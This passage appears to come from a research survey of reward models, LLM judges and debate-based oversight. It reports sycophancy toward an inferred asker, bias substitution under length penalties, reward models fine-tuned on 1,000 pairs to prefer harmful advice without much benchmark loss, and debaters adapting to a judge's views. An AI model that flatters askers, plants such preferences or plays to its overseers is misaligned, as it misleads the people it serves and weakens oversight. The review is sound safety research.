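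They considered two explanations for the lean. The first was political material in the datasets, but an audit found it in only about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and they removed it before training. The second was that false statements and right-leaning statements might share some habit of wording, such as more negations. A simple model based on three-word sequences had a similar lean on the statements written by language models, but not on the other three datasets. Wording therefore probably explains some of the lean but not most of it, although three-word sequences can't capture every feature of style.

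The lean also varied by topic. The figures below combine the average lean with the adjustment for each topic. Negative numbers mean left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns are on different scales.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained only on truth |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

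Another possible explanation is that left-leaning statements agree more often with established science. That could account for much of the first column, where climate change has the largest figure. It doesn't explain the second column well, because the models trained on truth leaned much further left on labour unions, where the dispute is more about values. The lean may come from pretraining, or GPT-3.5 may have written more convincing statements for one side.

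Later studies found a similar lean in chatbots. *IssueBench* (2025), which measures the positions chatbots take when helping people write, found them closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on 17 of 20 issues, but could not determine the cause. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews many such results, including a re-examination of earlier tests that found the same lean on a smaller scale.

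*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) suggests a different explanation, that chatbots adapt to the person they think is asking. Six chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaned left by default. When the prompt described the asker as a conservative Republican, their answers moved right eight times as far as they moved left for the opposite kind of asker. The paper interprets this as a sign that the chatbots normally assume a left-leaning questioner. But a chatbot that starts on the left also has more room to move right, which could produce the same asymmetry.

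These later tests used chatbots, so they don't show whether a reward model's lean depends on who is asking. Researchers could easily check this by adding a description of the asker to the statement pairs and scoring them again. A lean learned from preference data can also change in size during training. In the persuasiveness experiments, direct preference optimization increased Tulu 3's preference for conclusions it already accepted.

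### When correcting one bias feeds another

A developer who knows that a reward model favours long answers can subtract a penalty for length from its scores. The trained chatbot then writes shorter answers, as intended, but it may also change in other ways. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) studied how such a correction affects other features of the answers in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

They trained Llama 3.2 3B with a recent Skywork reward model and this corrected reward:

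corrected reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

With λ at 8, every extra 100 tokens cost 8 points. They ran the training four times each with λ at 0, 4 and 8. As the penalty rose from 0 to 8:

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
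| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have thought the correction worked. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage.

It is less clear how the penalty did this. Lamparth and colleagues argue that when length stopped raising the score, training pushed the chatbot toward confidence instead. Removing hedges shortens an answer, which reduces the penalty, and makes it sound more confident, which reward models tend to score higher. But a shorter answer also leaves less room to work out a fact, which might by itself explain some of the lost accuracy. The experiment also used only one small chatbot.

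### A numerical example

The theory behind this starts from a standard result about RLHF. If training keeps the new model reasonably close to the starting model, the best it can do is:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

A smaller β lets training move further from the starting model. Suppose the reward model gives one point for each standard deviation of length, confidence and accuracy, and β is 1. Only accuracy is really worth having. In the starting model's answers, length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence (long answers hedge more) and +0.3 with accuracy, while confidence and accuracy are unrelated. If the three features also follow a normal distribution, each one's average after training is the sum of its correlations with the rewarded features:

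- With length rewarded, average length is 1 − 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, confidence is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, and accuracy is 0.3 + 1 = 1.3.
- With the reward for length removed, length is −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2, confidence is 1, and accuracy is 1.

Removing the reward for length doubles confidence and lowers accuracy, even though the reward for confidence is unchanged. The reward for length had kept confidence lower because longer answers contained more hedges.

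With a different starting model, the same correction can have the opposite effect on accuracy:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

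This is also the idea behind the paper's main theorem. A benchmark for reward models scores a fixed set of texts, so its result is the same in all four rows. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from a fixed test set can always tell these outcomes apart, even if the tester knows the true quality of every text. They do not show how common such cases are.

A second theorem shows that developers can tell which outcome they have by training one model with the correction and one without it, then comparing the two on true quality and the other surface features. This works only for features they have thought to measure, and it requires a measure of true quality, which is easier to get for trivia than for arguments about speed limits.

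### Corrections that look successful

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting preference training and found none that reported all the evidence needed to rule out substitution. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 measured an improvement in the trained model's output but didn't track enough other features, and the remaining 13 didn't measure the effect on the output's quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* didn't measure this effect either, since it tested its retrained reward models on fixed texts and didn't train a chatbot with them.

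They also retested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all the answers in one benchmark, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same question, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. This second comparison matters more because training compares answers to the same question.

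A length penalty might encourage sycophancy, because it takes more words to explain to people why they are wrong. In 14,375 chatbot replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the chatbot and the question. In the training experiment, though, the penalty had no significant effect on how often the chatbot gave in to a user.

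### Evidence that content counts

Recent reward models are good at recognizing correct answers. On RewardBench 2, where the task is to pick the best of four answers, one Skywork model with 8 billion parameters scored 84.4% on factual questions and 78.1% on mathematics, compared with about 25% for guessing. The model couldn't have reached these scores if it chose answers by their style, unless the correct answers were also the more polished ones.

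Benchmarks can test whether a reward model follows correctness or style by setting the two against each other. RM-Bench, from 2025, takes a similar approach and reports accuracy with style controlled. Style still interferes in such comparisons, but not always in the expected direction. Lamparth and colleagues describe recent reward models that penalize length, apparently because their developers selected training data to prevent the usual preference for long answers. These models became less likely to choose a correct but wordy solution to a maths problem over a wrong but concise one.

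Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, provide stronger evidence that content matters. They tested two Skywork reward models on 799 pairs of answers to requests for advice about health, money, law and five other subjects. One answer in each pair was sound and the other was harmful but fluent and calm. A harmful answer might, for example, tell a parent that a doctor needn't check a small child after a first seizure. Neither reward model preferred the harmful answer in any pair.

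Length can't explain this result, because the harmful answers averaged 174 tokens and the sound ones 179. The harmful answers contained more hedges (3.4 against 2.6), so hedging could have given the models a small clue. The researchers made half the harmful answers recommend something dangerous and half discourage something necessary, so a model couldn't succeed by always favouring caution. But the harmful advice was plainly bad, and the result may not carry over to arguments with subtler faults.

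### Teaching a reward model to prefer harm

The same study shows how easily this preference can change. Puri and Prakash trained the reward models on 1,000 pairs from one subject, either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer marked as the better one. The training pairs were closely balanced for length and hedging. For comparison, they also trained on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was marked as better. These are the results for the Llama-based model:

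| Training | Harmful answer preferred | Average score of sound answer minus harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 37.1 |
| Politer medical answers | 9.5% | 3.0 |
| Harmful medical answers | 87.6% | −2.6 |
| Harmful financial answers | 97.6% | −3.6 |

The model's preference for harmful answers spread well beyond the subject it was trained on. In the seven subjects that the training hadn't covered, it preferred the harmful answer 86% of the time after medical training and 97% after financial training. On broad questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it did so less often, 17% and 37% of the time. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of harm causes harmful behaviour elsewhere. They had previously studied this in language models that write text.

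The two altered models lost only about 5 points overall on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, and 7 to 11 points on its safety questions, so a developer who downloaded one might not notice the change.

The reward models probably learned something about the advice itself, because the training pairs were balanced for length and hedging and a different language model wrote the test pairs. The labels determine which content the models reward. The original model's developers had used 26 million preference pairs, and 1,000 new pairs were enough to reverse its preferences.

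The internal activations suggest how this happened. A reward model scores a text by comparing its activations at the end of the text with a fixed direction, and a smaller angle gives a higher score. In the original model, sound answers were 14.9 degrees closer to this direction than harmful ones. Training on harmful answers first shrank this gap, then moved the harmful answers about one degree closer than the sound ones. After 10 of the 63 training steps, most of the gap had gone, but the model still preferred the sound answer in over 90% of pairs.

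Politeness training shrank the gap almost as much, to 1.2 degrees, but didn't reverse it. Measured against the spread between pairs, the advantage of sound advice fell from about 2.8 standard deviations to 1.3, so other features were more likely to determine the outcome. However, the politer answers were also 29% longer, contained 37% more hedges and were often less specific, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of politeness.

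Puri and Prakash didn't use any of these reward models to train a chatbot. The politeness-trained model would be a useful one to try, with training pairs that really do differ only in tone. It still scores sound advice higher most of the time, so it would pass a simple check, but a chatbot trained on its scores might learn to make up for bad advice with a warm tone.

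## How judges compare with experts on research proposals

LLM judges match experts poorly on research proposals. Most pick the better of two proposals only about half the time, and they approve most flawed plans. Surface style seems to explain only a small part of this. Many judges are too lenient, but stricter instructions don't make them better at telling good plans from bad ones.

Proposals are a demanding test of a judge because there are no results to check yet. The judge has to decide whether the planned experiment could answer the question. Suppose a council wants to test a lower speed limit on Mill Road by introducing it for a year and comparing the number of crashes with the fourteen last year. If last year was unusually bad, crashes would probably fall even without the new limit. A better plan would cover several years and include similar roads that keep the old limit. Both plans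 can be equally well written, so a judge can't detect the flaw in the first from its wording.

### Three ways to misjudge a plan

A judge that approves the council's first plan may like how it is written (surface bias), approve nearly everything (leniency), or fail to see the flaw (lack of expertise). These invented scores out of 10 show the difference, if 5 or more means approval:

| Plan | Expert | Surface-biased judge | Lenient judge | Judge without expertise |
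|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, plainly written | 7 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Sound, polished | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Flawed, plainly written | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Flawed, polished | 3 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

The lenient judge approves all four plans but ranks them correctly, so raising its pass mark to 8 would solve the problem. Changing the pass mark would not fix the other two judges. A real judge can have all three faults at once.

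### Building TASTE

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote questions that could have prompted these proposals, and the team added some questions of its own. Opus 4.6 then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions.

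Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each set of three proposals. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before researchers discussed the proposals with a partner, their preferences matched those of researchers outside the pair only 53% of the time. Afterwards, agreement was 68% when the researcher felt strongly confident, but no better than chance otherwise. Averaging two partners' scores without a discussion gave 57%, so the discussion did more than average out noise. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, which is easy to correct. Another 23% came from different expectations about how techniques or models would behave, and 21% from weighing importance, feasibility and novelty differently.

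The benchmark keeps only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart. No proposal appears more than ten times. This leaves 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues compared these labels with scores from the other discussion pair. Often neither of those two researchers had scored both proposals, so the team sampled a score for each proposal separately and checked which was higher. Agreement with the labels was 77% overall and 83% on the 50 proposal pairs where another researcher had scored both. Both figures come from researchers who had discussed the proposals, on pairs where one of them saw a clear winner, so someone reading alone would probably do worse.

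### The best model's 60%

The 19 models scored between 41% and 60%, with an average of 52%, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. If all 19 models had guessed, the best would have scored about 60%. Fable 5 may still have some skill, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning. When it scored proposals one at a time, more reasoning raised its score from 46% to 58%.

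Its results depended heavily on whether the two proposals answered the same question:

| | Different questions (74 pairs) | Same question (18 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 76% | 82% |
| Fable 5, questions shown | 69% | 31% |
| Fable 5, questions hidden | 61% | 47% |

On pairs from different questions, Fable 5's 69% is not clearly worse than the researchers' 76%, since the margin of error is again about 10 points. The overall gap between people and models is also less certain than it looks, because four proposals appear in ten pairs each. On the 52 pairs without them, researchers agree with the labels about 70% of the time and Fable 5 62%. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so the benchmark partly measures whether a model's judgments match that person's taste.

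Newer models weren't clearly better than older ones. Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, all released in July 2026, scored between 48% and 51%, while the small Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, scored 56%. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

### Could style explain the failure?

Style can't have misled the judges very often, because the proposals hardly differ in style. One model wrote them all, expanded each to 400–500 words and then compressed it to 200–250 words under the same headings. It did this ten times per proposal, and an LLM judge picked the best version. The researchers' instructions also warned them not to just pick out text that sounded like an LLM.

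But this doesn't show that the judges ignore style. A judge that normally chose the better-written text would score about 50% here, as most of the models did, because the texts differ little in style. TASTE measures what judges can do when style doesn't help them choose. Testing how they behave when style does vary requires an experiment that varies it deliberately, as SciStyleBench did.

Leniency can't explain the result either, because adding a point to every proposal's score doesn't change which of two is higher.

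The judges did seem to follow one irrelevant feature, how well a proposal answered its question. Researchers and models had the same rubric, which instructed them to disregard this. When Baig and colleagues had Fable 5 classify the models' explanations, it attributed 42% of verdicts on same-question pairs mainly to this feature, compared with 5% on the other pairs. Explanations can be misleading, but in a further experiment that didn't rely on them, hiding the question raised five models' average accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 points. That is only about three pairs out of 18, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect is real, these judges were responding to the content but applying the wrong criterion.

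### Approving flawed plans

A test that asks judges to approve or reject a proposal can detect leniency, which a pairwise test can't. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 proposals drawn from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, between 2022 and 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, keeping close to the original wording and leaving out the results. A second step checked the extracted claims against the paper.

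The labels come from the reviewers' soundness scores, not their overall ratings. The benchmark labels 641 proposals as sound and 458 as unsound, and excludes proposals that had middling scores or too much disagreement among reviewers. Because the reviewers had read the whole paper, some may have marked it down for problems that only its results revealed. Twelve machine learning researchers therefore judged 327 of the proposals from the plan alone, with one researcher per proposal.

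Under a standard prompt, 12 models approved 74.0% of the unsound proposals on average, which is the false-positive rate. They approved 91.8% of the sound ones. Ho and colleagues then tried a strict prompt that told the models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong. The false-positive rate fell to 19.9%, but the models now approved only 36.2% of the sound proposals. Here are the average and five of the models:

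| Judge | Standard prompt: unsound approved | Standard prompt: sound approved | Strict prompt: unsound approved | Strict prompt: sound approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8% | 94.8% | 5.6% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.3% | 98.1% | 23.6% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.0% | 99.4% | 60.7% | 76.1% |
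| Average of all 12 | 74.0% | 91.8% | 19.9% | 36.2% |

### Moving the pass mark

The gap between a judge's approval rates for sound and unsound proposals roughly measures how well it tells them apart. This gap averaged 17.8 percentage points with the standard prompt (91.8 − 74.0) and 16.3 with the strict one (36.2 − 19.9), so the strict prompt made the judges approve fewer proposals without making them better at telling sound from unsound.

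To see how this can happen, imagine that a judge gives every proposal a private score. Sound proposals average 6.0 and unsound ones 5.4, and both groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The only thing that changes is the pass mark:

| Pass mark | Unsound approved | Sound approved |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7 | 76% | 90% |
| 6.3 | 18% | 38% |

These rates are close to the real averages, although the judge's private scores are identical in both rows. The scores for sound and flawed plans overlap heavily. Leniency explains why the real judges approved so many flawed plans under the standard prompt, but not why they couldn't approve the sound plans without also approving flawed ones.

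The results varied by judge. For Opus 4.6, the difference between the approval rates grew from 25 to 39 points, and for Gemini 3 Flash it grew from 18 to 37. The strict prompt didn't necessarily help them notice flaws. The difference is always small for a judge that approves nearly everything, so a more central pass mark could explain the improvement. GPT-5.4, the best of the 12 under the standard prompt, rejected every proposal under the strict one.

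The judges were also lenient when compared with researchers who saw only the plans, so the reviewers' knowledge of the results doesn't fully explain the leniency. Under the standard prompt, the judges approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers called unsound. The strict prompt cut that rate to 15.0% and raised average macro F1 from about 49 to 56. However, the published scores imply that the researchers called about 74% of the proposals unsound, and a harsh judge gets a better F1 on such a set. The gap between the approval rates for sound and unsound proposals shrank from 26 points to 17.5 under the strict prompt.

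Ho and colleagues don't report a human agreement rate as a benchmark for the models, but their figures imply that the researchers' labels matched the reviewers' on roughly 260 of the 327 proposals, or 80%. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 matched the researchers on about 72% and the average model on about 50%. So the researchers' judgments are reasonably predictable, and GPT-5.4 came fairly close to the reviewers' level.

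### Surface features and planted flaws

Ho and colleagues also checked whether simple surface features could produce the same pattern. They classified the proposals by length alone, by the number of experiments and by the number of risks listed. These rules mostly rejected too many sound proposals, whereas the LLMs approved too many unsound ones.

This is only weak evidence against surface bias, since whether a rule errs toward approval or rejection depends on its cut-off. A rule that approved every proposal over 50 words, for example, would be very lenient. It would be more informative to check whether, among proposals with the same label, the longer ones are approved more often. These controls also leave out tone and confidence, which could still vary because the wording came almost directly from the papers. In another check, masking method names and other identifying phrases changed the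 models' overall predictions by only about one percentage point.

A test with planted flaws is more informative. Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and changed them so that the experiments no longer fitted the hypothesis. GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. A judge that looked only at presentation would have kept approving these proposals, unless the edits also made them read badly.

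This shows that GPT-5.4 follows the content closely enough to catch a severe mismatch. It doesn't show that the other 11 models do, and GPT-5.4 was the best at separating sound proposals from unsound ones. Ho and colleagues add that GPT-5.4 remains insensitive to subtler flaws. This pattern fits a lack of expertise better than surface bias, because anyone can see that parked cars are irrelevant, but recognizing the problem with a single bad year takes some knowledge of statistics.

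### 25,139 ratings by scientists

In the largest comparison with experts, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), scientists rated hypotheses about their own research. For each recent preprint (a paper posted before formal publication), 26 LLMs proposed hypotheses from its puzzle and background, and the researchers sent five of these hypotheses to one of its authors. The scientists, who came from biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences, gave 25,139 usable sets of ratings, from 1 to 9, for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to pursue the idea.

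Three LLM judges used the same rubric: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini with web search. None of their scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' scores on any measure. The judges scored almost everything in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists marked weak ideas harshly. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

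The judges seem lenient here too, but leniency alone can't produce a low correlation. Adding two points to every score, or halving the distances between scores, would leave a judge's correlation with the scientists unchanged. Rounding to whole numbers can weaken the correlation somewhat, because it turns small differences into ties, but the judges must also have ordered the hypotheses differently from the scientists. When the judges compared two hypotheses directly, which avoids the problem of crowded scores, they agreed with the scientists only 53–61% of the time, and their choices changed when Bao and colleagues rephrased the question without changing its logic.

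Some of the disagreement comes from information the judges lack. Scientists found a hypothesis more probable and were more willing to pursue it if it resembled their own ideas. A judge can't account for this preference without access to those ideas, and providing them reduced the disagreement in most settings.

Two judges rated LLM-written hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, which may point to surface bias. The scores were 7.30 to 6.20 from DeepSeek R1 and 6.67 to 4.36 from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges may have mistaken unfamiliar phrasing for new ideas. But the hypotheses also differed in content, so we can't tell from the scores whether phrasing or content made the difference. Rewriting the authors' hypotheses in an LLM's style and scoring them again would be an easy way to test this.

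### A judge that outdid individual experts

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) report a much better result in *The Alien Space of Science*. They recruited 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Each person compared one pair of research reports, and five people judged each of the ten pairs. GPT-5.5 agreed with 68% of their individual judgments, while two people judging the same pair agreed only 58% of the time.

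A judge can beat that 58% without having better judgment than an expert. Suppose four of five experts prefer report A. A judge that also picks A agrees with 80% of the experts, but only six of the ten pairs of experts, or 60%, agree with each other. With the level of disagreement in this study, a judge that always sided with the majority would have agreed with individual experts between 72% and 78% of the time. GPT-5.5 sided with the majority on eight of the ten pairs of reports. Random guessing would do at least as well about 5% of the time.

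The result is encouraging but imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% figure runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%. The paper relies on this judge for much of its evidence, and two of the researchers co-founded a company that sells research-discovery tools.

This study also isn't a test of proposals, because an automated system had already run preliminary experiments and written up the results. The judge therefore had evidence of whether an idea worked. That may largely explain why GPT-5.5 did well here when related models did poorly on TASTE, although the two studies also used different experts, criteria and kinds of text. Having the same judge and experts assess each proposal before and after the experiments would show how much the results help.

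### What kind of expertise is missing?

Ho and colleagues tested ScholarEval, which looks up related work before it scores an idea. At its strictest reported setting, it still approved 65.7% of unsound proposals, compared with 73.3% of sound ones. This suggests that lack of field knowledge isn't the only reason judges separate the two poorly. The 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 was more lenient than the 2-billion-parameter version, but somewhat better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. It approved 81% of unsound proposals, up from 69%, and 93% of sound ones, up from 72%.

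Judges may differ from experts partly because they don't know what experts value. Baig and colleagues separately asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more important. The models' answers about novelty correlated at 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences, but at only −0.22 to 0.12 with the models' own preferences. Their answers about importance correlated at only 0.07 to 0.23 with the researchers' preferences, but at 0.56 to 0.83 with the models' own. The models could apparently recognize a quality associated with the researchers' choices, but they gave it almost no weight in their verdicts.

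This kind of mismatch should be easier to fix than a lack of knowledge. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3 14B, a fairly small model, as a reward model on the scientists' preferences. It outperformed leading judge models by up to 27%, and its predictions agreed with the ratings more closely than reviewers agreed with one another. The text must therefore contain enough clues to predict much of what experts prefer, though some of those clues could be stylistic.

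Models can also be skilled researchers when they get feedback. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a separate benchmark from TASTE, had models and human experts design a series of experiments on eight AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing power of the best expert attempt to reach the same score (2.3 times the efficiency, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). But it saw the outcome of each experiment before designing the next, so it could recover from a poor first idea. A judge of proposals gets no such feedback. Opus 5.5 is also newer than any model in the TASTE results.

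SoundnessBench could help show whether LLM judges approve unsound proposals because they are too lenient or because they lack expertise. Its models explained each verdict and ICLR publishes its reviews, so researchers could check whether a judge's explanations for approving unsound proposals mention the flaws that reviewers found. If they usually do, the judge detects the flaws but gives them too little weight. If they rarely do, a stricter prompt will only make the judge reject more proposals, without helping it identify the unsound ones.

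## How judges respond to debaters and advisers

Most of the judges described so far read a finished text with nobody arguing about it, but in some proposals for supervising AI, other models try to convince the judge. Hearing both sides seems to help people judge disputed claims, but a single adviser who is wrong persuades many of them to abandon a right answer. LLM judges can also be persuaded this way, even when they can check the facts themselves.

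### Debate and consultancy

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. In consultancy, one model argues for a single answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. Experimenters usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always accepts the consultant's answer scores 50%.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose a model argues that a lower speed limit cut crashes on Mill Road from fourteen to five, but leaves out that roadworks closed the road for half the year. The judge may not know about the roadworks, but an opposing debater can mention them. The judge then only has to understand the objection, which is much easier than finding it. If true claims are easier to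 defend, rewarding models for winning debates should make them more honest.

All of this depends on the judge responding to the arguments. If the judge picks the side it already believed, mentioning the roadworks doesn't change its decision. An LLM judge that scores single debate speeches much as people do may still not respond to the arguments in a debate, because those speeches had no opponent and no right answer.

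In consultancy, where no one argues against the consultant, Akbir Khan and co-workers found in 2024 that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate (described in Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025, *Confirmation bias*).

### People judging claims about Covid

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 true or false claims about Covid-19, such as that cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that masks or vaccines didn't work. Each person judged a claim, discussed it for three rounds with one GPT-4o consultant or two GPT-4o debaters, and judged it again. The models could cite both reliable and unreliable websites, but the judges saw only the arguments.

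| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. The paper says debate helped mainstream judges most, because they were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, compared with 4.7 points for sceptics. The groups differ on this measure because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate, and that difference could be due to chance.

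The overall figure for consultancy combines two large, opposite effects. According to the study's session counts, accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant argued for the right answer and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one. In 140 sessions, the consultant argued against a judge who started with the right answer, and the judge gave up that answer in 71 of them (51%). Truth still made some difference, since consultants arguing for the right answer changed 75% of judges' wrong answers.

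Strong prior beliefs also made debate less effective. Judges who began with a wrong answer switched to the right one after a debate 62% of the time if their confidence was low and 33% of the time if it was high.

The way participants were selected weakens the comparison between debate and consultancy. Rahman and colleagues ran the consultancy sessions first, then kept 51 of the 68 people for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully. These people didn't know much more about Covid, since initial accuracy was similar, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. Assigning people to the two methods at random would remove this problem.

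*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) found that cognitive biases could move human debate judges' verdicts by 8.6 percentage points, regardless of which side was right.

### LLM judges of the same claims

Rahman and colleagues then replaced the human judges with LLMs. After a debate, GPT-4o was 69.8% accurate and the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B was 70.7% accurate, about the same as the human judges. Qwen did 19 points worse after consultancy.

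GPT-4o was more accurate when it played one of the human participants, with that person's age, politics and opinions about Covid. Its accuracy was 78.5% when the debaters were also given this description and 77.3% when they weren't. The improvement is surprising because many of the people it imitated were sceptics. Perhaps the long list of opinions about masks, vaccines and treatments helped GPT-4o retrieve relevant facts, but the study didn't test this. The descriptions didn't bring its verdicts on debates closer to the participants' verdicts, which it matched 66.1% of the time with the descriptions and 67.9% without.

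GPT-4o was both judge and debater, so the judge was no weaker than the models it judged. Its training data probably included a great deal about Covid, so it may not have needed the arguments. The gain over the judge's accuracy without debate is a better measure of what debate adds. Rahman and colleagues report that Qwen improved on that baseline only some of the time.

They repeated the experiment on 184 claims about climate change, using only LLM judges. Again, consultants who were right raised accuracy, those who were wrong lowered it sharply, and debates gave steadier results. GPT-4o was also affected by whether the debater with the right answer spoke first. About four in five of the climate claims were true, so a judge that leaned towards answering "true" would look accurate.

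### When the adviser is usually right

Recchia and colleagues studied a more realistic adviser than the consultant used in experiments that is wrong half the time, which few people would keep. They gave 192 people difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them that the model was right most of the time. Half of them read the model's arguments for both answers before chatting with it. Reading the arguments didn't improve accuracy overall, but it helped when the model was wrong. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even in the wrong ones.

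A good consultant can leave people more accurate on average than a debate does, but far less accurate on the questions it gets wrong. In the Covid figures, people were 84% accurate when the consultant was right and 37% accurate when it was wrong. If those rates held for a consultant that was right 75% of the time, people would be 72% accurate overall (0.75 × 84 + 0.25 × 37), slightly above the 70% they reached after a debate. Accepting everything the consultant said would make them 75% accurate.

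### Debaters who argue against their own beliefs

If lying is harder than refuting a lie, a debater should do worse when defending something it doesn't believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question several times in different words, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. The models then debated each other, and Claude 3.5 Haiku picked the winners.

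All four models won debates more often when they defended their own beliefs. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model on the same question, it tended to prefer the ones that went against the model's beliefs. It rated them as clearer and more relevant, and found that they gave more evidence and attacked the other side more.

Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes people more effort and leads to more elaborate stories, though they doubt whether this carries over to AI. A simpler explanation is that Haiku already shared the debaters' beliefs. When both sides wrote at the same time, Haiku chose the same position in 84.5% of its 24 verdicts on a typical question, even though the debaters changed. Chatbots often share opinions because their training is similar. If Haiku voted for the position it believed, debaters would win when defending their own beliefs, even with worse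 arguments.

That would be belief bias, and it would violate the condition that debate depends on. Stable verdicts could also mean that one position was easier to defend, since some of the dilemmas were fairly clear-cut. The two results come from different judges doing different tasks, so they may not conflict. If Haiku also rated the arguments, we would know whether it votes against the ones it rates higher.

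Researchers could test whether belief itself helps a debater by having two models that disagree each defend both positions against the same third model. If belief helps, each model should do relatively better than the other on its own side, whatever the judge thinks.

The debaters also adapted to the judge. When Carro and colleagues let them choose a side and described a judge whose views opposed their own, they often chose the judge's side. They rarely abandoned their own position without such a description. In debates where the models took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings, because it could answer arguments that the first had no chance to defend.

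### Leniency and discrimination

For research proposals, the gap between approval rates gave only a rough measure of how well a judge tells good from bad. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates this ability from leniency with two numbers:

d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

c = ½ × [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

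Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A higher d′ means that the judge is better at telling right from wrong. A lower c means that it accepts more answers of both kinds. In this invented example, half of the answers are right:

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
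| Original | 84% | 16% | 84% | 2 | 0 |
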